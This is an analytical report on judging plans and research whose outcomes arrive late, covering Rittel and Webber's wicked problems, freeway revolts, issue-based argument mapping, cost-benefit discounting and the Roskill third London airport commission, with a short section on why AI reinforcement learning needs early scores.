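# Judging plans and research whose consequences arrive too late to grade

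## Why a plan has no final test and no practice run

Governments, companies and research funders regularly commit to work whose most important results appear only years later. Somebody has to approve a motorway, a new school curriculum or a programme of basic research before this late outcome exists. Evaluators therefore distinguish between ex ante and ex post evaluation. Ex ante evaluation happens before anyone implements the project, according to the OECD definition used in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*. Ex post evaluation happens after at least some of the consequences have appeared, which is often too late to help with the decision being evaluated. Proposals for judging such work in the meantime fall into four broad groups: debating a plan among the people it affects, forecasting its consequences and scoring the forecasts, keeping each change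 small or reversible enough to try, and measuring something early that stands in for the late outcome.

The best-known statement of this difficulty is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. It argues that public policy problems differ in kind from those of science and engineering, and that planners were wrong to treat the two alike. Rittel and Webber gave an earlier version as a talk in Boston in December 1969, and the paper grew out of the disputes of the 1960s.

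### Planners under attack

The American public had turned against its professionals. Rittel and Webber mention protests against school programmes, urban renewal projects, police methods, welfare offices and the locations of highways. The highways did the most visible damage. Mohl (2008) reports in *The Interstates and the Cities* that one interchange in Miami took forty square blocks, including the black business district and the homes of some 10,000 people, and that expressways in Cleveland had displaced about 19,000 people by the early 1970s. Opposition began in San Francisco, where a planning map of 1948 showed ten freeways crossing the city. Neighbourhood groups brought the Board of Supervisors a petition with 30,000 signatures in 1959, according to KQED's *What Would San Francisco Have Looked Like Without the Freeway Revolt*. By the mid-1960s the opposition had spread to several dozen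 cities.

Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to make its planning more exact. President Johnson's *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (1965), from August of that year, announced a Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS, for the whole executive branch. The system would let officials identify national goals "with precision", look for the cheapest way to reach each one, and measure how programmes performed. His budget director, Charles Schultze, sent out the instructions in October, including a copy to the head of the CIA attached to *Letter to Honorable W. F. Raborn, Jr. from Charles L. Schultze* (1965). He asked for plans that usually covered five years, or longer for timber and large water projects. He also told agencies to state their objectives in numbers wherever they could. His examples included how many young people to train in Job Corps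 camps, how many children to give pre-school teaching, and how many hours the Voice of America would broadcast in Spanish.

The government pays for hours of broadcasting in the hope of some later effect on the listeners, and for pre-school teaching because of what the children may go on to do. The hours and the head counts are proxies, things that people measure or judge now in place of the late outcome. *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, later found this to be a general pattern. It concluded that reforms of this kind had been unprepared for the difficulty of measuring outcomes and had often fallen back on simple counts of output or workload.

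Rittel and Webber thought PPBS had shown how hard it is to find goals at all, and they called its successes rare. That evidence calls for caution, because the civilian agencies had less than six months to install PPBS, while the Defense Department had devoted several hundred analysts and more than ten years to its own version. GAO also attributes much of the failure to officials who drew up plans and measures without Congress, so the two branches never agreed on what good performance would be. A reform rushed through without Congress could have failed even if its goals had been easy to state, so the case for a deeper obstacle has to rest on the paper's own argument.

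### Chess and freeways

Rittel and Webber call a problem "tame" when the person solving it knows what would count as success and can see when it has come. Examples are forcing checkmate in five moves, working out the structure of an unknown compound and solving an equation. Deciding where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate or what to do about street crime is a "wicked" problem, by which they meant malignant or tricky, not immoral. They give ten properties of wicked problems and, as a remedy, propose running planning as a process of critical argument. Later critics have doubted that the two classes are so distinct. But the properties that concern testing can be judged separately from both the remedy and the classification.

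Their fourth property is that a wicked problem has "no immediate and no ultimate test" of its solution. With a tame problem, the few people interested in the answer control the test and can run it on the spot. A policy in force sends out waves of consequences over a practically unbounded period. Later waves may do harm that outweighs everything the policy had achieved, in which case it would have been better never to carry it out. Nobody can appraise the full consequences until the waves have run out, or trace every wave through all the lives it affects.

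This compressed argument contains several obstacles that people tend to group together as "long-term effects". They need separating because waiting removes only one of them.

### Why the test is missing

Unlike the other obstacles, delay can be overcome by waiting. If an investor buys a bond that repays its principal in thirty years, the result comes late but is unambiguous, because on the due date the borrower either repays or doesn't. The delay still makes it hard to learn in time, and the career of whoever made the decision may end before the result arrives.

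Most policies have no set date for judging their results. A hypothetical project might cost 100 at the start, yield 30 a year in years 1 to 5, and do damage worth 20 a year from year 6.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That year | −100 | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Running total | −100 | −70 | −40 | −10 | +20 | +50 | +30 | +10 | −10 | −30 | −50 |

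An evaluator who reports in year 3 finds a loss of 10, one who reports in year 5 finds a gain of 50, and one who reports in year 10 finds a loss of 50. All three have added correctly. The totals for years 3 and 8 are identical, although the project is about to show a gain in year 3 and has just fallen into loss in year 8. The year 10 total is no more final than the others, because the table's endpoint is arbitrary. If the damage had ended after year 7, the total would have stayed at +10, but one more year of damage would have made it negative.

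The example also shows a limit to what Rittel and Webber proved. The evaluator in year 5, with a gain of 50 so far, can call the project a success without waiting for its last effects if she has good reason to believe that all later harm will total less than 40. Physical decay or the end of a contract sometimes provides such a bound. The absence of an ultimate test makes a complete account of a plan's consequences impossible, but many decisions don't need one. The problem is worst when nobody can say how large the later effects might be, as with a freeway that redirects a city's growth for generations.

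A further difficulty is that the table can include only costs and benefits that somebody has noticed and linked to the project. The interstates sped up trucking and commuting, which people could measure, but they also pushed the edge of the metropolis outwards, closed small businesses and broke up congregations. Effects like these mix with so many other causes that eventually nobody can trace them back to the project. Better records make it possible to trace them further, at some expense. An observer with poor records is no better able to trace them in year 50 than in year 5, and may well be less able.

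Every entry also implies a comparison. Saying that a project yielded 30 in some year means that people were better off by 30 than they would have been without it. Nobody ever observes what would have happened without the plan, which is called its counterfactual. Rittel and Webber make this point under their ninth property, that people can explain a wicked problem in many ways and their choice of explanation determines what they do about it. Suppose a city blames its street crime on a shortage of police and enlarges the force. In the following years arrests rise, and offences rise slightly more slowly than the national product. These figures don't show whether the extra officers reduced crime, because nobody knows how many offences there would have been without them.

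On their account, a scientific hypothesis is refuted if it implies an effect under certain conditions and the effect fails to appear when those conditions hold. The city's officials have other ways to explain a missing effect. They can claim that crime would have risen still more without the new officers, blame an unusual influx of criminals, or plead that the effects need more time. Those who think the policy worked can point to the arrests, but these are a poor proxy because a larger force will tend to make more arrests whatever happens to crime. Only the plea for more time concerns delay. The claim about what would have happened without the new officers will be as hard to check in thirty years as it is now.

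Rittel and Webber conclude from this that the choice of explanation is logically arbitrary, and that people pick the one that suits their intentions. Their example doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The city acted only once and in every district, so it had nothing to compare the result with. If it had sent new officers to a randomly chosen half of its districts, the other half would have provided an estimate of what would have happened without them, as long as crime did not simply move to neighboring districts. Rittel and Webber rule this out by citing two other properties on their list: each wicked problem is unique, and it gives no opportunity for rigorous experiment. These are empirical claims that may be true of building a freeway but not of assigning police officers.

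Even if we knew all of a plan's consequences and what would have happened without it, people could still disagree about whether the plan was good. The third property of wicked problems is that their solutions are good or bad, whereas solutions to tame problems are true or false. Any qualified chemist can check a proposed formula against criteria that the whole profession accepts. But many parties have an equal claim to judge a freeway, they judge it by their own interests and values, and none of them has the power to set the rule for deciding. Suppose that in the invented project, the benefit of 30 a year goes to suburban commuters and the 20 of damage falls on the people who live beside the road. Combining the two into one total requires assuming whose losses count, and for how much. Mohl describes highway builders levelling central districts where few residents owned cars so that drivers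 from elsewhere could pass through.

People disagreed in the same way about the outcome in San Francisco. *San Francisco Freeway Revolt* (1971), an article in a journal for transportation engineers, faults the planners for never consulting local groups but still counts the result as a city without an adequate freeway network. Alan Boyd, the first US Secretary of Transportation, had told audiences in 1967 that the revolts around the country were "a good thing". More years of traffic data would not have settled the disagreement unless Boyd and the engineers first agreed on what a city's roads are for.

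### No practice run

Rittel and Webber's fifth property of wicked problems is that planners can't practise on them and learn from their mistakes, which makes each solution a "one-shot operation". A lost game of chess seldom matters to the next game or to people who do not play, and an engineer can run a mechanical design several times without penalty. But "one cannot build a freeway to see how it works" and then easily correct it. By the time anyone knows how it works, the builders have spent the money and the displaced families have gone. Rittel and Webber say the same holds for nearly all public services. The effects of an experimental curriculum, for example, follow the pupils into adult life. An attempt to repair the harm is a new plan with the same difficulties.

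The word "every" is too strong in Rittel and Webber's claim that every trial counts. A city that changes the timing of its traffic lights can change it back a week later, and although the delays can't be undone, they will have little lasting effect. Public actions vary in how long their effects last, and Rittel and Webber partly concede this when they write that every trial counts "whenever" actions are effectively irreversible and their consequences have long half-lives.

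Their sentence joins two conditions, late feedback and an irreversible decision, that can occur separately. A forester who plants an untried species may wait forty years to learn what timber it gives, but her decision stays largely reversible because she can fell the trees in any of those years and plant something else. A contractor who blows up a tenement learns within seconds whether the charges worked, but no one can put the building back. An urban freeway is a hard case because it meets both conditions. The demolition is finished in the first month, and the effect on the city takes decades to show.

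The difference affects which remedy will work. An early measurement that reliably predicted the forester's yield would save her most of the forty-year wait, but a similar measurement would not help the tenants of the demolished building. They could only have been protected beforehand, by a smaller first step or a decision to wait until more was known. A city can keep a policy fully reversible and still have no idea whether to reverse it, if the signs of success are thirty years away.

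### Why AI training needs its verdict early

These obstacles are stricter for developers who want an AI system to write plans or carry out long research, because reinforcement learning, a common method of training, depends on scoring the system's outputs. The system tries outputs, each receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system to produce more of those that score well.

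In one step of such training, a language model, a system that writes text, might write four answers to the same request, which a scorer rates 2, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so the answers differ from it by −3, 0, 0 and +3. The procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the last answer more probable and the first less probable, leaving the two middle answers roughly as they were. In this version, the adjustment for each answer is proportional to its score minus the average. Developers repeat the step many thousands of times with new requests.

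How a model's answers are scored during training depends on the request. If the request is a sum, a program can compare the answer with the known result, and if the request is for software, it can run the software against tests. These are tame problems in Rittel and Webber's sense. A housing policy can't be checked this way, but developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer, collect many such choices, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores answers quickly and as often as the training requires. For a plan with a ten-year horizon, the score is two steps removed from the outcome, since the reward model predicts what a human rater would approve, and the rater is guessing at what will happen.

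The method can work even when the reward is delayed. A chess program can play a whole game and receive a reward only at checkmate, and the training procedure then spreads the credit back over its moves. The game ends quickly, a loss harms nobody, and the program can play millions more. A training run for a large model lasts weeks or months. If the true score of a housing plan arrives after ten years, there is no reward to train on in the meantime, and the developers will have replaced the model several times by then. They could keep the plan and use its score to train a later model, but they would have only one score, where the method uses thousands, and it would be for a plan that an obsolete system wrote for a city that has since changed.

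A longer training run would not solve the problem either. If a model drafts four rival plans for the same site, the city can build only one. The other three will never have real-world results to score, however long the developers wait, but the training step needs a score for all four.

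## The view that plans can be argued over but not tested

Rittel, who held that plans can't be tested, proposed judging a plan by the reasoning behind it and by who took part in that reasoning. Before construction starts, a council can't know how a freeway will turn out, but it can learn which alternatives the planners rejected, what they assumed about traffic, and whether anyone spoke to the families on the route. If the planners overlooked a cheaper route, the plan is faulty however the freeway turns out, and the council can correct it at little cost.

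Rittel's *On the Planning Crisis* (1972) develops this answer and is based on a talk he gave the previous autumn to a seminar on systems analysis in Karlsruhe. Systems analysts had made their name in defence and space programmes, then offered the same methods for urban renewal, health and law enforcement. Rittel called their approach the "first generation" and considered several of its large projects failures. The "second generation" he wanted in its place treats planning as an argument among the people the plan affects.

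### Where analysis has to stop

First-generation textbooks told planners to understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, choose the best one, implement it, test it and modify it if necessary. The test comes only after implementation, which is too late for a freeway. Rittel's objection begins with the first step, because people can't finish understanding a problem before they work on solutions. A manager who wants advice on a new product can't write down in advance everything the adviser will need to know. If the adviser settles on five machines of a certain type, for example, he has to find out whether the factory floor can carry them, and nobody would have thought to ask that before he chose the machines.

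Rittel also doubted that planners could make up for the missing test by thinking further ahead. He defined rational behaviour as trying to anticipate the consequences of an action before taking it, and argued that even this leads to paradoxes. Tracing consequences takes time and money, so a planner should first trace the consequences of doing that, and so on without end. Every consequence also has further consequences, and there is no logical point at which to stop. The further she follows them, the less certain they become, so a more thorough analysis gives her less guidance about what to do now. Her predictions also depend on her model, so a complete model would have to describe its own influence on them.

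These paradoxes trouble only a planner who insists on tracing every consequence. Someone choosing between two kettles stops after ten minutes because more research isn't worth the effort, and she is probably right. The paradox about uncertainty is also overstated. If nobody can tell how two routes will compare in fifty years, but one of them will destroy 400 homes next spring, the homes are still a reason to choose the other.

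A weaker point still holds, and it is enough for Rittel's purpose. Every analysis takes some limits as given, and somebody chose which ones. Rittel's example is a company that delivers prefabricated building parts by lorry. The lowest underpass in its area limits the height of the parts, and an analyst would normally treat that height as a fixed constraint. But the company could pay to raise the underpass, or fly the parts over it by helicopter. Treating the height as fixed is a decision not to try to change it. Other people can challenge that decision even if they can't fault the analyst's calculations.

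### Planning as argument

Rittel wanted the people affected by a plan to make such challenges, because he thought they held much of the relevant knowledge. He described a "symmetry of ignorance" in which nobody knows better because of a degree or a position. He admitted that this was an exaggeration. A structural engineer knows better than the neighbours whether a viaduct will stand, though the neighbours know better which roads their children cross to reach school. Neither has special authority on whether faster commuting is worth the loss of a neighbourhood.

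Questions about what ought to happen come up at every step of planning. Rittel called the answers "deontic premises", meaning personal views that no professional training can justify. Nobody can recover them from the finished plan. A map with a freeway through the eastern district looks the same whether the planners chose the route for its firm ground or because they cared less about the people living there. So Rittel asked for methods that let others follow each step as the planners take it.

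Rittel called this exchange of reasons "objectification", in an unusual sense of the word. A measurement is normally objective if it makes no difference who takes it, but a judgement about a plan always depends on who makes it, so people can only explain its basis until others understand it, even if they still disagree. Rittel hoped that this would help people forget less, find the issues on which they disagreed most, and keep some control over those who planned on their behalf. He also wanted it to raise doubts, because "only doubt is a test of plans". On this view, the only test a plan can pass in advance is to survive the objections of everyone with a reason to object.

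He did not think argument would replace judgement. A planner who distrusts her immediate judgement of a plan might judge its capital cost, maintenance cost and safety separately. If she distrusts those judgements too and divides each into three parts, she has nine immediate judgements instead of one, and she still has to decide how to combine them. This helps her colleagues, who can now see which of the nine they would have made differently.

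### A map of one decision

A dispute that involves hundreds of people over several years is hard to follow. Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed a way to record it, called an issue-based information system, or IBIS. The basic units are issues, which are questions in dispute, and positions, which are possible answers. Noble and Rittel (1988), in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, explain that each argument then supports or opposes either a position or another argument, and that new issues come up along the way. An IBIS also has a separate category for questions of fact. A record of an invented freeway decision might begin like this:

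| No. | Kind | Entry | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue | Should the city build a freeway to the port? | |
| 2 | Position | Yes, through the eastern district. | Answers 1 |
| 3 | Position | No, it should spend the money on buses. | Answers 1 |
| 4 | Argument | The freeway would take lorries off the city's streets. | Supports 2 |
| 5 | Argument | It would destroy 400 homes. | Opposes 2 |
| 6 | Argument | Port freight can't travel by bus. | Opposes 3 |
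| 7 | Argument | New roads attract new traffic, so the streets would fill up again. | Opposes 4 |
| 8 | Question of fact | How much new traffic would the freeway attract? | Arises from 7 |
| 9 | Issue | Where would the displaced families live? | Arises from 5 |
| 10 | Issue | Should the port stay in the city? | Arises from 6 |

Entry 7 is an objection to one argument for the freeway, so someone who accepts it may still want the road for another reason. Evidence from other cities could help answer entry 8, but entries 1, 9 and 10 also require people to decide what ought to happen. Entry 10 illustrates a benefit Noble and Rittel expected from wide participation. The problem a designer notices may be a symptom of a larger one, and somebody is more likely to tackle the larger problem if more people take part. They also expected participants to spot difficulties the designer had missed. Years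 later, anyone can look up which objections the council heard before it voted.

The record doesn't produce a decision. It contains one argument for the freeway and one against it, and counting them doesn't show whether quieter streets are worth losing 400 homes.

In 1970, government agencies were trying out three versions of Rittel's system on paper, according to the abstract reproduced in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*. By 1988, Noble and Rittel had a computer version. Rith and Dubberly (2006), in *Why Horst W.J. Rittel Matters*, call Rittel's systems cumbersome but credit him with founding a line of research on recording designers' reasons that had produced more than 1,000 papers. Those papers are evidence of his influence on researchers, but not of whether the agencies that used his system made better plans.

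### No right to be wrong

A record of who knew what also matters when people want to hold a planner responsible. The tenth property on Rittel and Webber's list is that the planner "has no right to be wrong". They contrast planners with scientists as the philosopher Karl Popper described them. Scientists offer hypotheses for others to refute, and their colleagues don't blame them when a hypothesis fails, as long as they followed the rules. Planners set out to improve the world people live in, and Rittel and Webber hold them liable for the consequences.

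Taken literally, this rule forbids all planning, because no planner can foresee every consequence. It would also punish planners for bad luck if they were still alive when the harm appeared.

A more workable rule would judge the planner's conduct at the time. When a patient dies, a court can ask whether the surgeon took the care a competent surgeon would have. Similarly, a planner who tells the council that residents have agreed to a road when nobody has asked them is at fault even if the road turns out well. This kind of liability doesn't require a final test of the plan. It gives planners a reason to look for objections before the vote, but also a reason to keep awkward questions out of the record.

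Another idea in Rittel's second generation is hard to reconcile with liability. Because every plan is a venture, he proposed a "conspiracy model" in which the planner finds accomplices willing to share the risk. This may give people the courage to act, but if two hundred people approve a freeway, each can say the others made the decision. The risk is also shared unequally, since families on the route may lose their homes whether or not they joined the venture, and people not yet born can't join it.

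### Five criteria for a good plan

To hold planners responsible, we need some idea of what a good plan is, and planning scholars have disagreed about this. Alexander and Faludi (1989), in *Planning and Plan Implementation*, distinguish three views. If planning means controlling the future, a plan that nobody carries out has failed. If it means making decisions under uncertainty, success no longer depends on implementation, but it is hard to give strict criteria for a good plan. On the middle view, implementation still matters, but departures from the plan are acceptable as long as the outcomes are beneficial. They propose five criteria for a full evaluation: conformity, rational process, optimality ex ante, optimality ex post and utilisation.

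The invented freeway shows how these can conflict. Suppose the council holds open hearings, compares the road with buses, and adopts a plan for six miles of freeway because good forecasts predict that port freight will double. After the builders finish three miles, the port unexpectedly moves down the coast. The council rereads the plan, sees that the case for the road depended on freight, and cancels the remaining three miles.

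| Criterion | What it asks | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Did events match the plan? | Poor: half the road is missing |
| Rational process | Did the planners reason well? | Good: they compared alternatives and heard objections |
| Optimality ex ante | Was it the best choice on what people knew then? | Good, if the forecasts deserved trust |
| Optimality ex post | Was it the best choice given what happened? | Poor: buses would have been better |
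| Utilisation | Did later decision makers use it? | Good: it helped the council to stop |

All five verdicts can be correct, because each answers a different question. When the council voted, only rational process and optimality ex ante could be judged. Public argument can reveal a great deal about whether the process was rational. Optimality ex ante also depends on how far the forecasts deserved trust, which a well-run hearing doesn't establish. Judging optimality ex post requires waiting for the late outcome and also knowing what would have happened if the city had chosen buses.

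A Dutch case shows a similar disagreement in practice. The national government's Fourth Memorandum on Spatial Planning–Plus set out a policy of concentrating urban growth. *Stagnation in housing production* finds that development conformed well to the plan, but the plan did badly at improving decisions about the country's stagnating housebuilding. An evaluator who checked only where the new building had gone would have called the plan a success.

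Utilisation is the criterion closest to Rittel's view, because it treats a plan as a contribution to later debates. Waldner (2004) reports in *Planning To Perform* that the planning theorists Mastop and Faludi break this criterion into three questions: whether the plan bears on the decision at hand, whether it broadly agrees with the decision makers' other policies, and what the arguments are for and against following it.

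*Vain foresight* (Kaza, 2019) describes a city where measuring conformity to the plans would have missed most of what they did. Public and private bodies in Providence, Rhode Island, had made 20 plans for the downtown since the late 1950s, but by the mid-2000s only a few of the proposals had been carried out. Later plans had taken some of those from earlier ones. Kaza concludes that the early plans were useful because they shaped the later debates, even though nobody carried them out as written.

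He also thinks use is hard to observe. One American county had 43 plans in operation at once, some of which deliberately contradicted each other, and organisations often make their decisions in private. A more basic difficulty is that officials can consult a bad plan for decades. Shahab, Clinch and O'Neill (2019), in *Impact-based Planning Evaluation*, object that evaluations based on conformity or use tend to miss unintended effects. A freeway could match its blueprint exactly, and officials could refer to the plan at every stage, but the road could still cut a district in two. They would add criteria such as efficiency and equity, but these require evaluators to judge a plan's consequences, which is again difficult.

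### When everyone agrees and the plan is bad

A well-argued plan can still do harm because the participants may all hold the same false belief. Rittel's method is weakest in that case because it focuses on disagreement. He wrote that people who agree about something don't need to discuss or analyse it. Yet Rittel and Webber describe a consensus that went wrong in this way. A few years before they wrote, nearly everyone in America had supported full employment, high productivity and more consumer goods, believing that all would gain. Support weakened once people recognised that the economy's raw materials ended up polluting the air and rivers. During the consensus, people could have debated these goals openly and courteously without anyone mentioning pollution.

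Persuasion also depends on things unrelated to a plan's consequences. A property developer can send a lawyer to every hearing, while a tenant with two jobs may only be able to attend one. Even when both sides have equal time and skill, convincing the people at a hearing doesn't show that the freeway will relieve traffic. The same problem arises when AI developers reward a system for steps that a reviewer approves, because a step can convince the reviewer and still turn out badly.

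A sceptic can also ask how anyone knows that plans that have been argued over turn out better than others. If Rittel is right that there is no final test of a plan's results, comparing results cannot conclusively answer the question. Planners have seldom looked even at the results they could see. Waldner examined ten plans and zoning ordinances from a library that tries to collect excellent or innovative examples, and only two called for any later evaluation.

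Rittel can reply that he promised little. He expected deliberation to improve understanding, and hoped only that this would not make agreement less likely. Parts of his case are also easy to test without waiting for a plan's outcome. Researchers could give the same draft plan to a group of planners and to a mixed group of planners and residents, then count the serious flaws each group found. If the mixed group found more, that would support the claim that wide participation exposes hidden difficulties, but it would not show how much harm the remaining flaws will do.

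### Are wicked problems a separate class?

Other critics question the distinction between wicked and tame problems, on which Rittel based his case for a separate method. The philosophers Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argue in *Design, Science and Wicked Problems* (2013) that scientists face wicked problems too. They trace the wickedness to people's limited time and knowledge, the complexity of the systems they study, and the values involved in their choices, all of which affect research as well as planning. A scientist has no rule for when to stop investigating, and a team that launches a space probe may get only one attempt. If scientists can learn from evidence under such conditions, the lack of a final test is no reason for planners to give up on evidence.

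Rittel and Webber called their contrast a "cartoon", so they could concede much of this. They could also answer that the tenth property still separates planning from science, since nobody loses a home when a hypothesis about a distant star fails. But this defence makes the difference depend on whom an error harms, and a scientist running a drug trial can't claim immunity from blame either.

In *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), the public policy scholars John Alford and Brian Head argue that wickedness comes in degrees. They classify problems by how clear the problem and its solution are, and by how much the people involved differ in knowledge, interests and power. A city that knows how to treat its sewage but faces a bitter dispute over where to put the plant needs negotiation more than research. If Alford and Head are right, Rittel would have to withdraw what he told his audience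 in Karlsruhe, that all their problems were wicked. He could keep his and Webber's warning against taming a problem too early, because somebody has to judge how wicked a problem is, and people with a solution to sell will tend to judge it tame.

Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, also scholars of public policy, want to drop the category of wicked problems. In *Problematizing 'Wickedness'* (2019), they argue that the distinction between wicked and tame problems rests on a mistaken picture of science, and that problems aren't inherently either. In their view, people give a problem its structure through political work, which is harder when they are further apart. This argument rejects Rittel's label but leaves much of his method intact, since opponents can find out how far apart they are by exchanging reasons.

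These criticisms weaken the claim that planners can only argue, because evidence may settle some parts of a wicked problem. In the invented freeway example, one such part is entry 8, how much new traffic the road would attract. The council could ask each side to write down a forecast before the vote, then compare the forecasts with traffic counts two years after the road opened.

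## The view that consequences can be predicted and the prediction scored

A council that writes down traffic forecasts and checks them later is treating its plan as a set of predictions. The planners whom Rittel and Webber criticised already made such predictions. Using cost-benefit analysis, they estimated the costs and benefits of each alternative, put a money value on both, and ranked the alternatives by the total. They used this method to judge effects decades before they would occur, but few of them later checked whether their forecasts had come true. Researchers have since checked forecasts for roads, railways, dams, regulations and environmental damage, so we can now judge the method by its record.

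### Adding up the years

Analysts don't simply add the yearly figures, because £100 today is worth more than £100 in fifty years. They shrink each later figure by a discount rate and add up the results to get the plan's net present value, or NPV:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs the analyst expects in year t, and r is the discount rate. Σ adds the results for every year from year 0 to the end of the forecast. An analyst accepts a plan if its NPV is above zero and, among rival plans, recommends the one with the highest NPV.

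The usual justification is that money earns a return. At 4 per cent a year, £14 invested today grows to about £100 in fifty years, so a loss of £100 in year 50 counts as a loss of £14 now. The effect depends heavily on the rate:

| Discount rate | £100 in year 10 | £100 in year 25 | £100 in year 50 | £100 in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £91 | £78 | £61 | £37 |
| 4% | £68 | £38 | £14 | £2 |
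| 7% | £51 | £18 | £3 | £0.12 |

Discounting also changes the problem of a plan that has no final test. The invented project from the start of this report cost 100, earned 30 a year for five years, and then did damage worth 20 a year. If the damage never stops, the undiscounted running total falls without limit. But at a discount rate of 4 per cent, the NPV settles at about −377, and the damage after year 50 accounts for only 70 of that. An analyst can therefore stop counting at some point without changing the answer much, provided that the yearly damage doesn't grow as fast as the discount rate.

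But discounting makes the verdict depend on the rate. Suppose a dam would bring net benefits worth £200 million today and do £1,000 million of damage in year 50. At 4 per cent the damage counts as £141 million, and the dam passes. At 3 per cent it counts as £228 million, and the dam fails, even though the engineering forecast is the same.

The investment argument for discounting is strongest if someone actually sets aside the £141 million and pays it, with interest, to the people the dam harms, and if money can compensate for their loss. A separate argument is that people will probably be richer in fifty years, so a given loss will hurt them less, but that forecast may be wrong about the farmers below the dam. Economists can estimate returns and growth, but how much a loss to people not yet born should count is one of Rittel's deontic premises.

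### Keeping the losers in view

A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The British planner and economist Nathaniel Lichfield tried to correct this with his planning balance sheet, which he developed from the 1950s onwards. Its rows list the groups a plan affects, including the organisations that would build and run it, its users and the people living beside it. For each group, the analyst records the costs and benefits of every alternative, in money where there is a sensible price and otherwise in hours, homes or words. A balance sheet for the invented freeway would show the city's construction cost, the hours saved by commuters and the 400 households losing their homes, and the council would have to weigh these itself.

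Morris Hill thought that Lichfield had left out the goals a plan is meant to serve. In *A Goals-Achievement Matrix for Evaluating Alternative Plans* (1968), he argued that a cost or a benefit has meaning only in relation to a goal that the community holds. Hours saved on the road are a benefit if people want faster journeys, and the size of the benefit depends on how much they want them. In his method, planners list and weight both the community's goals and the groups affected, then record how far each plan would advance or set back each goal for each group.

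The table applies a simplified version to the freeway and the buses. It pairs each goal with the group most affected, combines the two weights into one, and scores each plan from −2 to +2.

| Goal | Group most affected | Freeway | Buses | Council's weight | Residents' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster journeys to work | Suburban commuters | +2 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Fewer lorries on city streets | People in the centre | +2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
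| Keeping homes | Eastern district | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Low public spending | Taxpayers | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With the council's weights, the freeway scores 8 + 6 − 4 − 2 = 8 and the buses score 4 − 1 = 3. With the residents' weights, the freeway scores 4 + 4 − 10 − 2 = −4 and the buses score 2 − 1 = 1. The ranking reverses even though both sides accept every forecast in the table.

This is useful for the council to know before a vote, because it means more traffic studies won't end the dispute. But it doesn't settle whose weights to use. The arithmetic also treats a score of +2 as exactly twice as good as +1, and there is seldom any basis for that. If the freeway fills with new traffic and the lorries come back, its second score is wrong whatever the weights.

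### The third London airport

Britain tried cost-benefit analysis on its largest scale yet in planning a third London airport. In 1968 Anthony Crosland, the minister responsible for trade, set up a commission under a High Court judge, Eustace Roskill, to establish when London would need a new four-runway airport and to recommend a site. The National Archives' *Board of Trade*, a catalogue entry for the commission's papers, lists what the commission had to consider, including population and jobs, noise, farmland, existing property, air traffic control, defence, travel to the airport and cost.

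The commission reduced about 80 possible sites to four. Three were inland, and the fourth was at Foulness on the Essex coast, where builders would first have to reclaim land from the sea. In December 1970 Roskill wrote to the government recommending Cublington, a village in Buckinghamshire, with a first runway to open in 1980. Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, prints his letter. Travel time counted heavily in the result. The historian Duncan Needham explains in *Maplin* that passengers would have spent so much longer getting to the coast that an airport there would have needed subsidies to survive.

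Critics first attacked the prices used in the analysis. According to the geographer John Adams, the best-remembered were £50,000 for a Norman church at Stewkley, which was the amount of its fire insurance, and £9,300 for a human life. A church's fire insurance may reflect the cost of repairs, but it doesn't measure how much people would pay to keep a building that has stood for eight centuries.

Others objected to the weights. Colin Buchanan, the commission's only dissenter, thought that any inland site would be "an environmental disaster". The new prime minister, Edward Heath, agreed. He wrote that the environmental pressures at a site like Cublington must outweigh "any small financial advantage of a more central site", as Needham reports. Like the residents in the matrix, Heath could accept the travel times and still prefer the other plan.

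A speaker in the House of Lords questioned the travel times. He complained that engineers had proposed fast links between Foulness and central London and that the commission had rejected them in a single paragraph (Hansard, 1971). Rittel's low underpass raised the same issue. Taking a slow journey to the coast as given amounts to deciding not to pay for a faster one, and here that decision affected the largest advantage of the inland sites.

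Crosland thought the commission had worked in the wrong order, because it drew up a short list of sites with room for four runways before it examined when London would need them. He told the Commons that the commission's own best forecast put the completion of a third runway no earlier than 1995 (Hansard, 1971). If it had looked at the need first, it might have considered smaller sites. He still defended its members against the charge of caring only about money, and pointed to page after page on noise and regional planning.

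Needham sets the forecasts for 1980 beside the outcome. The figures for 1973 come from the newly created Civil Aviation Authority.

| | Passengers (millions) | Flights | Flights the existing runways could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roskill Commission, 1971 | 56.6 | 482,000 | 478,000 |
| Civil Aviation Authority, 1973 | 58 | 488,000 | 502,000 |
| Outcome, 1980 | 40 | 441,173 | |

The commission's passenger forecast was 42 per cent too high, but its forecast of flights was only 9 per cent too high. The flight forecast was closer partly because the commission overestimated both the number of passengers and the number on each flight, and these errors offset each other. It expected about 117 passengers per flight, and the actual figure was about 91.

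An error of 9 per cent is small for a forecast made ten years ahead, but it was far larger than the gap on which the commission based its case for a new runway by 1980. The commission expected demand to exceed capacity by 4,000 flights, less than 1 per cent of the total. The aviation authority forecast slightly higher demand but no shortage of runways, because it expected controllers to use the existing ones more efficiently. A forecast has to be more accurate when a decision depends on a smaller margin, and no traffic forecast of the time was accurate enough for this one.

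In 1971 Heath's cabinet overruled the commission and chose Foulness, known from the following year as Maplin. The next government abandoned it in July 1974, when its estimated cost had reached £650 million, more than double that of the next alternative. The Airports Commission's *Interim Report* (2013), from a later official inquiry into the same question, confirms that neither airport was built. London's extra passengers went to Heathrow and Gatwick, and later to a new terminal at Stansted, a site that Roskill's commission had placed ninth on its long list.

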